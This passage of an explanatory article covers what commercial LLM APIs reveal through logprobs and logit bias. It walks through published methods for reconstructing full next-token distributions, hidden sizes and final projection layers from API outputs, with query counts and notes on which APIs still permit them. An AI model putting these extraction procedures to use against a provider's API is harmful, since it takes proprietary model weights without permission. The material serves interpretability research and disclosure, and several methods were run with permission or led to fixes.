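# Interpreting closed-weight language models through API access alone

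## What an API reveals about a language model and what it hides

A closed-weight language model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does with any input. Outsiders can only send the model a prompt and receive a reply, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mostly reach the public this way. With an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and look at every intermediate result.

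The difference matters for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, because most of the field's tools need the weights. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, observe that the models that most need this kind of study are the least open to it. The work falls to the developers, or to academics who study small open models and hope the findings carry over. The remaining option is to work with whatever the API returns. Researchers call access black-box when they get only text, grey-box when they also get some internal numbers or controls, and white-box when they have the full internals. The main commercial APIs fall between black-box and grey-box, and they moved closer to black-box during 2025 and 2026.

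### From a prompt to a list of scores

When a user sends the prompt "Is Paris in France?", the provider's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of $v$ entries, often 100,000 or more. The model then looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is called the hidden size and is several thousand in a large model. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a toy model with $d = 2$, a single layer, and only three possible next tokens: Yes, No and Maybe.

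At each token position the model keeps a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the prompt. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then adds its own output. Chlenski and colleagues write the state after layer $l$ as

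$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer $k$. Each of these states is a hidden state. Say that in the toy model the vector at the last position of the prompt starts as (1, 0), attention adds (1, 2) and the MLP adds (1, 1). The sum comes to (3, 3).

Before the model scores any tokens, it rescales this sum to a standard size. Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. The root mean square of (3, 3) is 3, so the result is (1, 1). A sum of (30, 30) would also give (1, 1). This step removes the original length, and Chlenski and colleagues point out that the outputs therefore carry information only about the rescaled vector.

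That rescaled vector is the last hidden state, $h$ for short. The model multiplies it by the final projection layer $W$, a matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = Wh$$

A logit is the raw score of one token. If the toy model's rows are (1, 1) for Yes, (1, 0) for No and (1, −1) for Maybe, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. All three logits are computed from the two numbers in $h$, so they cannot vary freely. For any prompt, the logit for Maybe equals twice the logit for No minus the logit for Yes. Real models have a similar constraint on a much larger scale, and outsiders have made extensive use of it.

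So far the user has received nothing. The vectors, the matrix and the raw logits all stay on the provider's servers.

### From scores to a sampled token

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which for the toy model is 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107.

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Log-probability | Logit + 5 | Probability after adding 5 |
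|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 7.389 | 66.5% | −0.408 | 7 | 66.5% |
| No | 1 | 2.718 | 24.5% | −1.408 | 6 | 24.5% |
| Maybe | 0 | 1.000 | 9.0% | −2.408 | 5 | 9.0% |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities where they were, because the factor $e^5$ multiplies both the top and the bottom of each fraction and cancels. The same holds for any other constant. The log-probability (logprob) of a token is the logarithm of its probability, and it equals the logit minus a constant that all tokens at that step share:

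$$\log P(t) = \text{logit}_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}$$

$C$ is 2.408 with the original logits and 7.408 with the shifted ones, but someone who sees only logprobs cannot tell which set the model computed. The logprob of Yes minus that of No is still 1 in both cases, the same as the gap between the two logits. This difference, called the log-odds, lets an outsider measure the hidden state along one direction, because it equals $h$ multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' rows of $W$.

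Providers that return logprobs return them only for the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, called the top-$k$ logprobs. With $k = 2$, a user of the toy model would see −0.408 for Yes and −1.408 for No, and could calculate that the remaining probability is 9%, all of which belongs to Maybe. When 100,000 other tokens share the remainder, the user knows its total and that none of those tokens is more likely than the last one listed, but not how the remainder is divided among them.

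The serving software then picks a token. Usually it divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, applies softmax, and draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the toy model's probabilities sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2%; at $T = 2$ they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) defines logprobs at $T = 1$, so under that definition the temperature can change which token is picked but not the logprobs. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the whole procedure repeats for the next token.

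Some APIs also let the user add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token just before the draw. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's long-standing chat interface, allows values from −100 to 100, where −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively guarantees it. A bias on one token changes the probabilities, unlike a constant added to every logit. In the toy example, adding 2 to the logit of Maybe makes the logits for Yes, No and Maybe 2, 1 and 2, and the probabilities become 42%, 16% and 42%. Yes is still 2.718 times as likely as No because neither of their logits changed.

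Users who get no logprobs can still send the same prompt many times and count the replies. OpenAI's chat interface generates up to 128 completions per request. A batch of that size would estimate the toy model's 9% for Maybe with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is tolerable for a three-way choice but useless for a token with a probability of one in a million. A logprob would give that token's probability in a single request, provided the token was among those the API listed.

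Logprobs are themselves noisy. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. The causes they name include the provider processing other users' requests in the same batch and routing successive requests to different chips. OpenAI used to offer a seed setting for repeatable sampling, but it never guaranteed exact repeatability and has since deprecated the setting. Any method that needs precise logprobs has to average over repeated calls.

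### What researchers do with the weights

Someone with the toy model's weights could find out how it came to prefer Yes, for example by using the logit lens, which applies the normalisation and $W$ to the running sum at an earlier stage. The starting vector (1, 0) gives all three tokens a logit of 1.41. After attention adds (1, 2), the sum is (2, 2) and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The MLP then changes only the vector's length, which normalisation removes, so attention produced the preference for Yes. An API user couldn't tell this from the final probabilities, because a model whose MLP produced the preference could give exactly the same ones.

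Another standard method is probing, in which the researcher trains a small classifier on hidden states to test whether they encode some property, such as whether a statement is true. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and observes how its behaviour changes.

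Researchers need to read a model's hidden states to use probes and sparse autoencoders, and to overwrite them to use patching and steering. According to Chlenski and colleagues, the APIs of most widely deployed models offer, at best, logprobs for a few tokens.

### How access narrowed

OpenAI's API used to expose more than it does now. Its older completions interface had an option, echo, that returned the prompt along with the reply. With the logprobs option, it also returned the log-probability of every token in the prompt, so a user could score any text, including text the model would almost never generate. In 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting the two options together.

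Logprobs for the tokens that the model itself generated remained available. The maximum $k$ rose from 5 in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial from that December, to 20 in the current chat reference. Until March 2024, the logprobs that OpenAI returned included the effect of any logit bias, so a user could add a large bias to an unlikely token to bring it into the list, read its logprob and then correct for the bias. Since then, OpenAI has returned logprobs computed before the bias is applied. The bias still affects which token the model generates, but it no longer brings hidden tokens into the list. OpenAI made the change in response to research showing that outsiders could use the old arrangement to extract the final projection layer. It emailed some customers about the change but made no public announcement.

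Google moved in the opposite direction for a while. In July 2025 Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". That was generous, given that logprobs show which tokens nearly won and nothing about why, but it was a real gain in access. It did not last. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed logprob support across closed models because automated graders had come to rely on it, and found that the newest Gemini models no longer offered it. (Hsiao ends up recommending that graders ask models to state their confidence in words.)

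Hsiao's paper is inconsistent about when Google dropped logprobs from Gemini. The main text says it happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the supplement says it happened from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, suggests an explanation. The developer who started it had been getting logprobs from the preview versions of both models until one day both began to return an error stating that the model did not support them. Another developer reported the same breakage. If they are right, Google switched logprobs off for both models together, at some point after 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, rather than at either model's launch. This is only forum evidence, though the error message is hard to misread. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that Gemini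 3.6 Flash also lacked logprobs on Vertex AI and Google's AI Studio, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another developer found that Google's newer programming interface had no fields for requesting them.

Anthropic's Claude has never returned logprobs, according to Hsiao, and Chlenski and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason.

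Chlenski and colleagues also left out the GPT-5 family because, they said, it exposes no logprobs to users. Hsiao disagrees and ran experiments on logprobs from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's documentation mostly supports Hsiao. *Using GPT-5.2* says that the model accepts requests for logprobs only when its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much text a model generates for itself before it replies, is "none", the default. At any other level, it returns an error. The guide applies the same rule to GPT-5.1. The original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions reject all such requests, so Chlenski and colleagues' statement is true only of those first models.

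It is harder to establish how many logprobs the later models return. The general reference allows 20, while Hsiao lists a maximum of 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported getting up to five from GPT-5.1 but hitting server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as soon as they requested two. Later in the thread, a request for 20 succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on GPT-5.4 mini. It is safer to test the endpoint before planning a measurement on these models than to trust the stated limit.

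OpenAI tightened the rule further with the GPT-6 generation. *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top_p (which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens) from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, which the guide presents as the company's most intelligent model, has no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Sol does not have one either, so developers who upgrade from GPT-6 Sol, which does, lose logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna keep the setting, which implies that they can still return logprobs.

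### What the APIs return in late 2026

All the models below return sampled text. They differ in the numbers that come with it.

| Models | Logprobs | Largest $k$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off | 5 in Hsiao's survey (5.2 and 5.4); 20 in OpenAI's general reference | OpenAI, Hsiao |
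| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, by implication | 20 in the general reference | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No; the first two returned them for a time | – | Hsiao, users' reports |
| Claude, all versions | Never | – | Hsiao |

The older models that return logprobs without conditions are disappearing. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, though its October list of models still included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with no shutdown date. Logprobs are easier to get outside the three biggest developers. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. Those included every available model from xAI and many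 open-weight models that other companies host.

OpenAI's chat reference still includes logit bias, though it warns generally that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. The GPT-6 guide does not list logit bias among the settings to remove. In the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, one developer claims that the bias silently does nothing when a request also sets a temperature or top_p. An easy test is to send such a request with a bias of 100 on a token that would make no sense in context. If the bias works, the model should produce that token every time.

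Providers also withhold the model's reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the first word of its answer, each produced through the same steps of hidden state, logits and sampling. OpenAI offers summaries of this text. According to the reference for its newer Responses interface, it can also return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which developers can pass back in a later request but can't read.

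The hidden text changes what a logprob would mean even if the API supplied one. Write $r$ for the reasoning. The probability of an answer to a prompt is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

A logprob on the answer would describe only the last factor, for the one $r$ that was sampled. Once the reasoning has reached Yes, that factor may be close to 1, however uncertain the earlier steps were. A user can avoid this problem by turning reasoning off if the model allows it, which GPT-6 Astra does not. The logprobs then describe how the model answers without reasoning, which may differ considerably from how it answers with reasoning.

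## Rebuilding the full output distribution from partial answers

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an API that lists 20 logprobs leaves out the other 99,980, which hold more information than their tiny probabilities suggest. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. The 1,000 most likely tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but the reconstructions were 45% worse when the network received only those tokens' probabilities.

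Outsiders can recover the missing values with the logit bias. The number of requests depends mainly on whether the API returns logprobs that include the bias.

### Measuring every token against a reference

OpenAI's returned logprobs did include the bias until March 2024. For APIs of that kind, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the most likely token as a reference, $R$. To measure another token $i$, the user adds a large bias $B$ to it, which lifts it into the top-$k$ list, and reads the logprobs of both tokens. Write $z$ for a logit, $y$ for a returned logprob and $C'$ for the constant that all tokens share once the bias is in place. Then

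$$y_R = z_R - C', \qquad y_i = z_i + B - C'$$

and subtracting one from the other removes $C'$:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The paper prints $-B$ here, but this is a sign error and the term should be $+B$. Suppose $z_R = 2$, $z_i = -3$ and $B = 10$, and ignore all other tokens. The bias raises token $i$ to 7, so $C' = \log(e^2 + e^7) \approx 7.007$ and the API returns $y_R \approx -5.007$ and $y_i \approx -0.007$. The difference $y_R - y_i$ is $-5$. Adding 10 gives the correct gap, $z_R - z_i = 5$, while subtracting 10 would give $-15$.

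When the API lists five logprobs, one request can measure four tokens alongside the reference. The user repeats this across the vocabulary and sets $z_R$ to 0, which gives every logit relative to $R$. Softmax then converts these logits into the full distribution. The bias has to be large enough to lift even the least likely token into the top five. OpenAI's limit of 100 was enough for most of the models and prompts that Carlini and colleagues tried.

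They also found a way to get logits for many prompts from one request. The user gives one token, $x$, a bias so large that the model always generates it, and gives four other tokens a smaller bias that brings them into the returned list but keeps them less likely than $x$. The model then generates $x$ repeatedly, and at each position the API returns the logprobs of the same five tokens after a text that is one $x$ longer. A request for $m$ output tokens therefore yields four logits for each of $m$ different prompts. This helps anyone who needs the distributions for many prompts and doesn't much care which prompts they are.

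### Why using all five logprobs works badly

The reference takes up one of the five places in the list. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, derived a formula that does without it, and Carlini and colleagues found an equivalent one. If the user adds the same bias $\beta$ to $k$ tokens and reads their biased probabilities $p'$, the original probability of token $i$ is

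$$p_i = \frac{p'_i}{e^{\beta} - e^{\beta}\sum_j p'_j + \sum_j p'_j}$$

where the sums run over the $k$ biased tokens. The formula is exact on paper. In the example above, with a bias of 10, token $i$ has a biased probability of 0.9933, and the formula correctly returns its original probability of 0.67%.

With a bias of 40, the unbiased tokens together keep a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. A 32-bit number close to 1 can't represent a difference that small, so $\sum_j p'_j$ rounds to exactly 1. The two large terms in the denominator then cancel, and the formula gives token $i$ a probability of 100%. The reference method still works, because the logprobs are −35 and 0 and the gap is still −35 − 0 + 40 = 5. A smaller bias would avoid the cancellation but might not bring the tokens into the list. Carlini and colleagues tried the five-token version but had to repeat many requests with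 adjusted biases, and it was slower and less precise than measuring four tokens at a time.

### A single logprob and a bias of −1

Carlini and colleagues also considered a much more restrictive API, one that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. A bias of −1 can't lift an unlikely token into view. It does shrink that token's share, though, and the top token's probability rises slightly as a result. If $y_{\text{top}}$ is the top token's logprob without the bias and $y'_{\text{top}}$ its logprob when token $t$ has a bias of −1, the probability of $t$ is

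$$p = \frac{e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

(The main text of the paper calls $p$ a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix shows that it is a probability.)

In the toy model from the previous section, Yes has a logprob of −0.4076. Lowering Maybe's logit by 1 raises this to −0.3490, so the ratio of Yes's old probability to its new one is 0.9431. The formula gives (0.9431 − 1) / (0.3679 − 1) = 0.090, which matches Maybe's probability of 9%.

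The method takes one request per token, plus one without any bias. It works poorly for rare tokens. If $t$ has a probability of one in a million, the top token's logprob moves by about 0.0000006, which rounding or server noise easily hides.

### Searching without any logprobs

Some APIs return only text but still accept a logit bias. At temperature 0 the model picks the token with the highest biased logit, so the smallest bias that makes it pick token $i$ equals the gap between the logit of $i$ and that of the token it picks without a bias. Morris and colleagues find that bias by binary search. They start with a tiny bias and double it until the model picks token $i$, then repeatedly halve the interval that must contain the threshold. Each token's search is independent, so a user can run them in parallel.

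For the same gap of 5, suppose the search starts with the range 0 to 100. Token $i$ wins with biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, loses with 3.125 and 4.6875, then wins with 5.46875. After these seven requests, the gap is known to be between 4.69 and 5.47, and each further request halves that range.

Morris and colleagues tested the search on a copy of Llama 2 that they ran locally behind a simulated API, and compared it with sampling replies at random and counting them. The search produced usable distributions in fewer queries because random sampling almost never turns up very unlikely tokens.

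Searching one token at a time wastes most of the information a reply could provide. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens per request. When the model outputs one of 300 biased tokens, the user learns that its biased logit is at least as high as those of the other 299. Carlini and colleagues collect these inequalities and, after every reply, calculate the range in which each logit must still lie. Their first version sets each token's bias according to the midpoint of its current range. The model then outputs the tokens with the widest ranges too often, so the replies provide little information about the rest.

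The improved version chooses biases that give every token a roughly equal chance of winning. With 300 tokens, it sets each bias as if the token's logit were about 98% of the way up its current range, so that any given token rarely wins.

Carlini and colleagues measured precision as the number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agree. The last column is their number of queries per logit multiplied by a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

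| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plus four tokens | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five tokens, no reference | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens at once, midpoint biases | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
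| Many tokens at once, balanced biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

Hiding the logprobs therefore didn't stop the best method, but it did make it need about 15 times as many queries. There is little room to improve on 3.7 queries per logit. A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits, so finding a logit to 18 bits after the binary point, within a range of 100, takes at least 3.0 queries on average. That bound assumes the logits are independent, which they aren't.

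### Measuring a few thousand tokens instead of all of them

In the toy model, any two logits determine the third, so a user who has worked out the rule from earlier prompts needs to measure only two. Finlayson and colleagues use the same kind of constraint in real models, where all the logits for a prompt are calculated from $d$ numbers. Once a user has the full outputs for $d$ suitably different prompts, measuring about $d$ logits for each new prompt is enough to calculate the rest.

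They estimated the number of API calls for a model resembling GPT-3.5 Turbo, with $v = 100{,}000$, $d = 4096$ and $k = 5$:

| Method | Formula | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search without logprobs | $v \log(\beta_{\max}/\epsilon)$ | 800,000 |
| All $k$ tokens, numerically unstable | $v/k$ | 20,000 |
| One token as reference, stable | $v/(k-1)$ | 25,000 |
| Randomly varying API with $n = 4$ versions | $nv/(k-2)$ | 133,000 |
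| After collecting $d$ full outputs | proportional to $d$ | 800 |

Here $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest bias allowed, 100, and $\epsilon$ is the desired precision, one millionth. The figure of 800,000 for binary search is too low because it corresponds to a base-10 logarithm. Each query halves the interval, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives about 2.7 million. The 800 in the last row is also slightly low, since it is based on the unstable rate of five tokens per call. At four per call it would be 1,024.

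The fourth row covers an API that can return different logprobs for the same request, as OpenAI's did. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that the provider runs the model on several machines with slightly different outputs, and that any of $n$ versions might answer. Combining logprobs from different versions would make the rebuilt distribution inaccurate, so they leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request and use the gap between their logprobs as a fingerprint. Biases on other tokens don't change this gap, so the user can group replies by version. The fingerprint takes up two of the five places in the list, and the user has to keep sending requests until the replies from one version cover the whole vocabulary.

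This works if the outputs fall into a few distinct groups. If they scatter around an average, as Chauvin and colleagues later found with GPT-4.1, the user has to average repeated measurements instead.

The methods were cheap at early 2024 prices. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost of getting 4,096 full outputs with the stable method at $512, or about 12 cents per prompt. Carlini and colleagues used the four-token method on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, to study their final projection layer.

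### Which APIs still allow this

These figures describe APIs that have since changed. Google changed its API after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their work, and OpenAI's change of March 2024 disabled every method above that relies on biased logprobs. The searches still worked because they only need to see the top token. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that OpenAI was relying on the cost of these searches to deter people. With the best search and no earlier data, collecting 4,096 full outputs would take about 1.5 billion queries. After that, each further prompt would take only about 15,000, and one group could collect the initial outputs and publish them for everyone else.

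GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like the best remaining candidates among OpenAI's models, since neither is a reasoning model. A search could fill in the values beyond their top 20 logprobs. But the search depends on temperature 0, so it would not work as described if the forum claim is right that setting a temperature disables logit bias. The user would then have to compare how often the two tokens appear over many random samples.

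This is less likely to work on reasoning models. *openai chat completions*, the documentation for a third-party tool that routes requests, lists both logit bias and logprobs as unsupported for these models. It is wrong about logprobs for at least GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, so it is only weak evidence about logit bias. A clean search is impossible on GPT-6 Astra whether or not it supports logit bias. The model accepts no temperature setting, and its hidden reasoning can differ between requests, so the user would not be measuring the same distribution each time.

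Companies that host other developers' models may still allow the methods that need few queries. The API specification from Weights & Biases, for example, includes logit bias, logprobs and top logprobs as options in the same request. It doesn't cover whether the returned logprobs include the bias, but a user can find out by adding a bias of 100 to an unlikely token and checking whether that token appears at the top of the list.

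An API that removes logit bias altogether blocks all the methods in this section. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an API.

### How rounding reveals the shared constant

All the methods so far recover logits only relative to one another. In exact arithmetic, no method could do more, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token wins under any set of biases. But computers round their results, and *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that this rounding can reveal the constant to someone who sees only the chosen tokens.

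The effect occurs because the 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent small numbers more finely than large ones. The spacing between neighbouring representable numbers doubles at every power of two, for example from $2^{-19}$ between 16 and 32 to $2^{-18}$ between 32 and 64.

Chen and Gong compare two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The gap is 2 in both, so the probabilities are identical. The user adds a bias of 2 to the first token and $4 + 3 \cdot 2^{-21}$ to the second:

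| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token with bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token with bias, exact | $32 + 3 \cdot 2^{-21}$ | $31.875 + 3 \cdot 2^{-21}$ |
| Spacing of representable numbers | $2^{-18}$ | $2^{-19}$ |
| Second token after rounding | 32 | $31.875 + 2^{-19}$ |
| Result | Tie | Second token wins |

The extra $3 \cdot 2^{-21}$ is three-eighths of a step in the first case, so it rounds down to zero. In the second case it is three-quarters of a step, so it rounds up. If the server breaks ties by choosing the first token, two models whose published probabilities would match exactly return different tokens for the same request.

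To measure a logit this way, the user adds known biases to it and checks whether the sum has crossed a power of two. The user first finds two tokens with two queries, one without a bias to find the top token and one that suppresses it to find another. A binary search of up to 23 queries then measures the gap between their logits, and three more queries show how the server breaks ties. Above the power of two, the outcome of each test depends on where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of four small steps, so the user needs up to three queries to find its position in the cycle. A final search of up to 21 queries finds the logit itself. The whole procedure takes at most 52 queries for a pair of positive logits and 49 for a pair of negative ones. A user who already knows all the relative logits can calculate the rest from one exact value.

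The limit of 52 assumes that the user knows the approximate range of the logits. Chen and Gong chose this range using internal scores from separate calibration prompts, which an outsider wouldn't have. Across 11 open models, the method was exact on all 504 prompts whose logits fell within the chosen range. On the 200 prompts whose logits fell outside it, it gave wrong answers for 103 and no answer for 97. Searching 34 possible ranges removed the need for calibration and recovered logits for all 64 prompts on GPT-Neo, but took an average of 2,428 calls per prompt.

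Chen and Gong also tested vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for serving models. With a version of the method that searched two ranges and could switch to other tokens, they recovered exact logits from Qwen3-0.6B for all 128 prompts on each program, at an average of 118.5 calls per prompt. They ran all the servers themselves under fixed settings. In a separate test on two small Pythia models, changing the batch size shifted the logits slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed between batch sizes. They did not test a commercial API, and on a busy one there may be no single exact value to recover.

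The constant doesn't affect a model's ordinary output, so knowing it does little to explain an answer. But it does let outsiders recover a part of the final projection matrix that probabilities can't reveal. Adding the same vector to every row of that matrix shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong recovered the missing part for TinyStories-260K, which has a vocabulary of 512 and a hidden size of 64. Using only the tokens the model chose, they reconstructed the whole 512 × 64 matrix, up to a change of coordinates, with a relative error of a few parts per million. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices, of which only about 260 were for the exact logit. The rest were used in ordinary binary searches for relative logits, so the number of choices would rise steeply with a vocabulary of 100,000.

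Their proposed fix is to subtract the highest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2), so any bias has the same effect on both. In a test with artificially shifted logits, the original procedure gave different winners in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons, and the fix reduced this to zero. Subtracting the highest logit after adding the bias made no difference, because the rounding had already happened.

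The fix had almost no effect on normal use, changing none of the chosen tokens across 9,216 random sets of biases. When Chen and Gong set biases close to the point where two tokens tie, the fix changed 369 of 3,168 choices, all in cases where rounding had originally produced an exact tie. Developers would still need to be careful about where they put the subtraction, because some other settings, such as penalties for repeated words, depend on the logits' absolute values.

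## Recovering the final projection layer

An outsider with full logit vectors for enough prompts can calculate some of the model's weights. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. showed this independently in early 2024. Both groups worked out hidden sizes that OpenAI had kept private, and Carlini's group also extracted the final projection layer, $W$, from two of the company's commercial models.

### Why the outputs reveal the hidden size

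A model calculates all its logits from the $d$ numbers in its last hidden state, so its logit vectors lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of a space with one dimension per vocabulary token. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), they have mostly studied it as a limit on which probability distributions a model can express. An outsider can also use it to find $d$ by counting the dimensions of the subspace.

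Take a new toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2. The table gives its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $h = (1, 2)$ | Prompt 2, $h = (3, 1)$ | Prompt 3, $h = (2, 5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The outsider sees the three columns of logits but not $W$ or the hidden states. The third column, (2, 5, 7, −3), equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. For token C, that is 7.8 − 0.8 = 7, and the same two multipliers work for the other three tokens. Only two columns are independent, so three prompts are enough to show that $d = 2$. The column from a fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two.

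For a real model, the outsider places the logit vectors from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$:

$$Q = WH$$

$W$ has $v$ rows and $d$ columns, and the columns of $H$ are the $n$ unknown hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent columns it has. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $d$, however many prompts the outsider adds.

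The rank equals $d$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $d$. $H$ could have a lower rank if the prompts all produced hidden states in a smaller subspace. In the toy model, prompts with hidden states (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) would make $d$ look like 1. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by using more than $d$ random prompts.

Another problem is that outsiders recover logits only up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, and these constants can raise the rank by one. Subtracting the same reference token's logit from every logit in a prompt removes them. With A as the reference, the toy columns become (0, 1, 2, −2), (0, −2, 1, −1) and (0, 3, 5, −5), and the third is still 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. Finlayson and colleagues instead subtract each prompt's average log-probability, which has the same effect. In both cases the outsider is studying $W$ with one fixed row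 subtracted from all its rows. Chen and Gong later recovered this missing row from rounding errors.

### Finding the rank of imprecise data

Computers round their results, so in practice no column of $Q$ is an exact mixture of the others. The outsider therefore uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard procedure that rewrites the matrix as

$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the space of logit vectors. $\Sigma$ holds one singular value for each direction, in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how strongly the data vary along its direction, and it is zero if the data have no component in that direction.

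The toy matrix has singular values of 10.82, 3.87 and 0. If a small error turned the 7 into 7.01, the third value would rise to about 0.002, and the exact rank would be 3. The second value would be only 2.8 times smaller than the first, but the third would be almost 1,900 times smaller than the second. The numerical rank, which is the number of singular values before the largest such drop, would still be 2.

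Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every new prompt adds another large singular value, so there is no drop. With more than that, the number of large values stops growing. The outsider doesn't need to know $d$ in advance and can add prompts until this happens. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 prompts beyond $d$ were enough.

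Finding the size requires logits for only slightly more than $d$ tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary, because that many rows of $Q$ almost always have the same rank as the full matrix. Learning the size is therefore much cheaper than extracting the layer.

### From the size to the matrix

The same decomposition also provides most of what there is to know about $W$. Multiplying both sides of $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$ by $V$ gives $QV = U\Sigma$, and since $Q = WH$,

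$$U\Sigma = W(HV) = WG$$

The outsider can calculate the left side. $G = HV$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that depends on the unknown hidden states. The result is therefore $W$ after an unknown change of coordinates:

| Token | True row of $W$ | Recovered row of $WG$ |
|---|---|---|
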